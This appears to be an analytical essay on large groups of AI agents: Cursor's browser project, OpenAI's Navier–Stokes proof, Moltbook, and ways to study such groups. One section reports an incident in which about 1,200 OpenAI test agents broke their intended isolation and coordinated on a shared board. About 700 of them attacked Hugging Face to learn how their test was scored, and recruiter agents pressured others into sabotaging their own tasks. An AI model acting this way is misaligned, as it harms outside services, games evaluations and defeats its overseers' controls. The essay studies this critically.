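Cursor, a company that makes programming software, had agents build a web browser from scratch to see how far they could get on a project that would take a human team months. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the company's own account, Lin reports that Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project and that they wrote over a million lines of code. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, puts the number of agents in the thousands. The two figures may refer to different stages of the work.

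Cursor began with something close to a peer team, whose agents coordinated through shared files. According to Plushcap's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a summary of Lin's post, this caused bottlenecks and made the agents averse to risk. For example, if 300 agents must take turns to update one task list, and each update takes two seconds, an agent can wait ten minutes for its turn. The risk aversion probably has a similar cause to the passivity of larger teams in the shared-budget experiment.

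Cursor then replaced the peer team with a hierarchy. Planners and sub-planners (the equivalent of middle managers) created the tasks, and workers carried them out without having to consider the whole project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was finished (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*).

This seems to conflict with the experiment in which teams of ten did worse under an orchestrator than with a forum, but the tasks were different. Agents searching for the best solution can all work on the whole problem, whereas the parts of a browser have to fit together, so somebody has to decide which agent builds what. Cursor's experience is also weaker evidence than an experiment, because a company that keeps changing a system until it works usually improves several things, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

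Opinions of the browser differed, partly because people judged it by different standards. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Conffab's reprint of a note by Willison, describes the browser displaying Google's home page mostly correctly, but with badly styled buttons, a huge plus sign floating near one of them, and a garbled name on the tab.

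Goldman calls the browser project buggy, incomplete and expensive. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told her he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today", but said earlier models could not have produced anything as good.

The number of lines is a weak measure of quality, because agents that duplicate one another's functions also write more lines. A browser is also a favourable choice of project. Willison points out that browsers have conformance suites, ready-made tests of whether a browser behaves as it should, which make the job much easier. Agents can use these tests to check their own progress, which also helped the small teams that shared discoveries. The browser agents ran GPT-5.2, a model several generations old by the end of 2026, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what a later group would do.

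Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) describes a product based on this research, available to some paying customers from February. The company evidently thought the approach was worth selling, but that doesn't show that customers need hundreds of agents at once.

### The Navier–Stokes project

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed within a finite time, a breakdown they call a singularity or a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The official problem has four versions, A to D. Proving A or B would show that the motion stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that it can break down.

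OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents reached a solution. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It set agents running an unreleased model, still in training, to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. It divided the agents into groups of various sizes. Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups and C and D to others.

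The agents first succeeded on an easier problem, the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved one version of it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.

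Later, OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the solution had received such prompts. It had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours producing and checking a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

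The arrangement resembles the separate teams of ten that outperformed one team of 100, except that people and Codex also carried ideas between the groups. The 10,000 agents therefore did not organise a research programme by themselves.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens for every message, so they spent most of their effort on their own work rather than on messages. If each message had gone to only one agent, and no two messages had linked the same pair, they would have linked only about 5% of the 50 million possible pairs among 10,000 agents. OpenAI doesn't describe who wrote to whom or how the agents divided the work, so these totals are little evidence of how well they coordinated.

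Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the project's computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million.

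The agents also started close to the end of a long human effort. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built a singularity from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations. But when they combined the layers, the outside force acting on the fluid lost the smoothness that the prize problem requires. The remaining step was to find a similar construction with a smooth force. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a very large group can finish a promising approach than that it could find one.

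### The present status of the proof

A successful check in Lean is strong evidence that the theorem is true, if the code states the real problem correctly, but much weaker evidence that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean version doesn't follow the written proof.

One of their examples concerns a bound on the solution of an auxiliary equation, $N^{-1}F$, in terms of the function $F$ that goes into it. The paper and the Lean code give

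$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \quad\text{and}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

Each side measures how large a function and its derivatives can get, up to the order shown, and $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. Controlling $m$ derivatives of the solution requires four further derivatives of $F$ in the paper but five in the Lean code, so the code proves a weaker statement. In another example, both the bound and the argument for it are different.

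Bastounis and colleagues show with a school-level example how this can happen. They gave a chatbot a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when x is at least −1, and a proof that factorised the expression wrongly. They asked it to write that proof in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors, so the check succeeded although the original argument was wrong.

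Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. GPT-6 Astra produced the Lean version after the large group had finished, so the mismatch is probably not a sign that the 10,000 agents coordinated badly.

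The Clay Mathematics Institute has not announced a decision on the prize. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) still refers to "claims" of a solution and says that the institute is following how mathematicians' understanding develops. The institute deliberately evaluates solutions slowly, so the lack of a decision after three months is not a sign of doubt. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

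On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a second solution, stronger than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Their fluid reaches infinite speed without the smooth outside force that acts on OpenAI's. Their proof was less complete than OpenAI's when they announced it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that it depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

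### How much the teamwork contributed

Noam Brown attributed the result mainly to a very powerful model and gave teamwork less than 10% of the credit. He knows the project well, but his figure is an opinion, since OpenAI never ran a smaller group for comparison.

Understanding AI suggests he may have meant that a single agent would probably have found the proof eventually. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about 100 years. But large groups waste effort, so one agent could need much less time. If output grows with the number of agents raised to the power of 0.6, which is near the middle of Toby Ord's estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, 10,000 agents produce as much as 251 agents working without any waste. By this rough calculation, one agent would need about two and a half years, and a group of 1,000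 about two weeks.

On those figures, teamwork would be nearly the whole reason the proof was produced in September, but would have done little to make it possible. The figures are only illustrative. OpenAI started with fewer agents and added more, so 880,000 hours is an overestimate, and nobody has measured the exponent for this model. The calculation also assumes that one agent could solve the problem at all, which a smaller run would have tested.

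Alpöge and Buckmaster's work allows only a poor comparison with OpenAI's. They had worked on related problems for nearly a year, using Codex and Anthropic's Claude, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). By 22 August they had a verified proof of a blow-up for the Euler equations with an outside force. So mathematicians working with AI could get close to OpenAI's result without its 10,000 agents.

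But the problems and models differed, and by November the two could read OpenAI's published proof. The earlier efforts may not have been wholly separate either. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

### How about 1,200 agents organised themselves

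In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity test tasks. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 ended up sharing a message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scoring them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the group worked. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to over a thousand transcripts.

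An agent with an impossible task opened the board on the evening of 8 July to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 per participant.

The board's growth also depended on OpenAI's schedule. Many more agents joined after the company launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. Activity peaked on 11 July and fell as runs ended, including those of every main coordinator Wijk and colleagues identified in the attack. Participation therefore reflected when agents were running as well as how attractive the board was.

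The group's activity changed as it grew. Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, but later the agents used most messages to share information or ideas. Some agents with identical tasks formed what they called "exact task teams". Dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks also joined larger projects whose results would be useful to all of them.

An agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] did much of the dividing up of these projects. It found the board about ten hours after the board opened. The agent that had started the board had the same task and gave PHASEONE[big] a summary of what the group knew. PHASEONE[big] then reasoned that it should build a way to delegate, "not own everything", and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents.

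The agents that accepted these assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. PHASEONE[big] was an influential coordinator, but it sent only about 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, so the group was far from a team with a single orchestrator.

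Leadership also shifted as the work progressed. On 11 July another agent made a technical advance and quickly became an important coordinator of the attack. Its rise is more informative than Ada's in the Minecraft colony, because it followed from something the agent had done.

PHASEONE[big] assigned several long-running agents to act as recruiters. They looked for agents with little of their budget left and asked them to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Some recruiters applied considerable pressure. A number of agents did crash or end their own runs this way, and gave the others useful information.

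Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Nobody tested this, but the experiments give good reason to believe it, because an agent working alone can't sacrifice its own task and then benefit from what it has learned. Jha and colleagues saw the opposite behaviour in agents trained with individual rewards, which stopped sharing. OpenAI's training for teamwork may have contributed to this difference.

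The agents adopted terms such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" to avoid interfering with one another's work on shared systems. Nobody had given the group these conventions, so they count as emergent behaviour, although the models had probably learned the words from human programmers, who use much the same ones when sharing a system.

The rules didn't always work. Some efforts to coordinate broke down into conflict, and PHASEONE[big] complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Much smaller teams have the same problems. Nothing in the account suggests that these problems disappear in a group of 1,200, but it doesn't measure how much effort was wasted, so we can't tell whether they were worse than in a group of 12.

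During the main period of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. This does not show that 90% of agents would follow any such group. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, which may have made them easier to persuade. The analysis also leaves out the tens of thousands of agents that never took part. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the message times and sort the messages with an imperfect classifier, so the hour-by-hour account is approximate.

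### Agents on a public network

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a different kind of unplanned group. Its agents have no joint task and different people run them, so it is closer to the open internet than OpenAI's test was. It is also harder to interpret, because a post may come from an agent following general instructions, an agent whose owner told it what to write, or a person using an agent's account. Only the first kind of post is good evidence of what agents do when people leave them to interact.

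Activity is the easiest thing to count on such a network and probably the least informative. One person can open many accounts, and many accounts may never post. A large number of comments doesn't prove that agents are talking to one another, because 1,000 posts could receive ten comments each and no replies to those comments. Better measures are how many comments receive a reply, how often two agents reply to each other in turn, and how long their exchanges last.

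Two agents may write the same phrase because one copied the other, because they run the same model, or because their owners gave them the same instructions. Someone who only counted matching names would mistake the Anthropic agents that independently chose the same branch name for imitators. To estimate the effect of copying, researchers could run a control group of agents with the same models and instructions but no network access, and record how often they still produce the phrase.

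Timing may help to distinguish what agents post on their own from what people tell them to post. If software wakes an agent at fixed intervals, its posts should be evenly spaced, while a person's requests come irregularly and mostly when that person is awake. But an owner who rewrites an agent's standing instructions can change everything it posts without affecting when it posts. No analysis of public posts can fully rule this out, so researchers would need some owners to share their agents' instructions.

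### Who anticipated such groups

Anderson writes of the recent incidents that "none of this was unanticipated". In 2025, Hammond and colleagues had warned that agents could collude, and that a group could acquire harmful abilities or aims that none of its members had alone. Another paper, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, had warned of rogue swarms. Brown made a more hopeful version of the point in June 2025. According to Understanding AI, he compared the AI systems of the time to cavemen because they lacked cooperation and civilization.

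These predictions were right about the kind of thing that would happen, and they were a good reason to take precautions. But as Anderson and Understanding AI report them, they don't include a date, a number of agents or a form of organisation, so they gave OpenAI no basis to expect a group of about 1,200 agents in the second week of July, with recruiters and a system of vetoes.

More specific expectations were less accurate. OpenAI expected its test agents to stay isolated. According to The Pioneer, Brown said of the start of OpenAI's work on the Millennium problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." In January 2026 Willison predicted that somebody would build a full web browser mostly with AI by 2029, and when he saw Cursor's project he wrote that he might have been off by three years. It is arguable whether a browser that "kind of works" counts, and he was predicting the product rather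 than the behaviour of the group that built it.

OpenAI successfully extrapolated from a smaller group in one sense. After nearly 100 agents had solved the Euler problem, it judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the remaining problems and moved its agents there. But this only required OpenAI to judge which problem the agents could solve, not to predict how 10,000 of them would work together, and it improved the model along the way.

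It might have been possible to predict that more such groups would form. Anderson reports that OpenAI had cleared an earlier message board without noticing it, and that the agents eventually set one up again. He also describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, so two developers' models did something broadly similar. The OpenAI cases may not be independent, because some of the company's models had encountered the group during training. Even so, the cases suggest that agents that get stuck on a task will often use a channel to other agents if they can find one, and researchers could test this prediction safely.

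### What cases without comparison groups can establish

A single case is enough to show that something is possible. The July incident shows that a thousand agents can divide up work without a human designer, and the Navier–Stokes project shows that a company can keep about 10,000 agents running on one problem and get a valuable result.

A case can't show how often similar outcomes occur, because people don't choose at random which cases to publicise. Companies tend to announce successes, and investigators tend to study disasters. If ten companies each try a project with a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and the public may hear only about the successes. Unusually, OpenAI said what else it had tried. It started on all six open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. That doesn't make its success rate one in six, because it moved agents away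 from the other five.

Finding the cause is even harder. For each case, the table gives another explanation for what happened and a comparison that would help test it.

| Case | What happened | Another possible explanation | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | A hierarchy worked where shared files had failed | Cursor improved other parts of the system too | Several runs of each arrangement with the same model, budget and tests |
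| Navier–Stokes | A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof | A stronger model, the Euler solution and ideas from other groups | A group of 1,000 with the same model and prompts, given more time |
| Hugging Face incident | Most agents on the board joined the attack | Agents that found the board were already inclined to cheat | A sealed test with a harmless task, in which randomly chosen agents get a board |
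| Moltbook | Agents post similar messages | They share models or instructions | The same agents without access to one another's posts |

The order of events can sometimes provide part of the evidence that a comparison would. On 11 July, one agent confirmed another's discovery and posted the result, and hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to follow it up. They worked in separate environments on many different tasks, so it is very unlikely that they all changed direction at that moment by coincidence, and the board almost certainly spread the change. The sequence can't show how many agents would have done the same after reading a single message, without seeing that hundreds of others were already involved.

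None of these cases can show the effect of group size either, because each had only one main group. A trend across the hundreds of agents at Cursor, the 1,200 on the board and the 10,000 on Navier–Stokes would not isolate that effect, because the tasks, models and instructions also differed.

The transcripts from the July incident could still help with prediction, because they show what many of the agents had read before they joined a project or declined to. Researchers could use them to estimate how an agent's chance of joining depends on the number of agents already taking part, as Baumann and Starnini did for political posts. They could then use that estimate to write down a forecast for a new group, and run the group in a sealed test to check the forecast.
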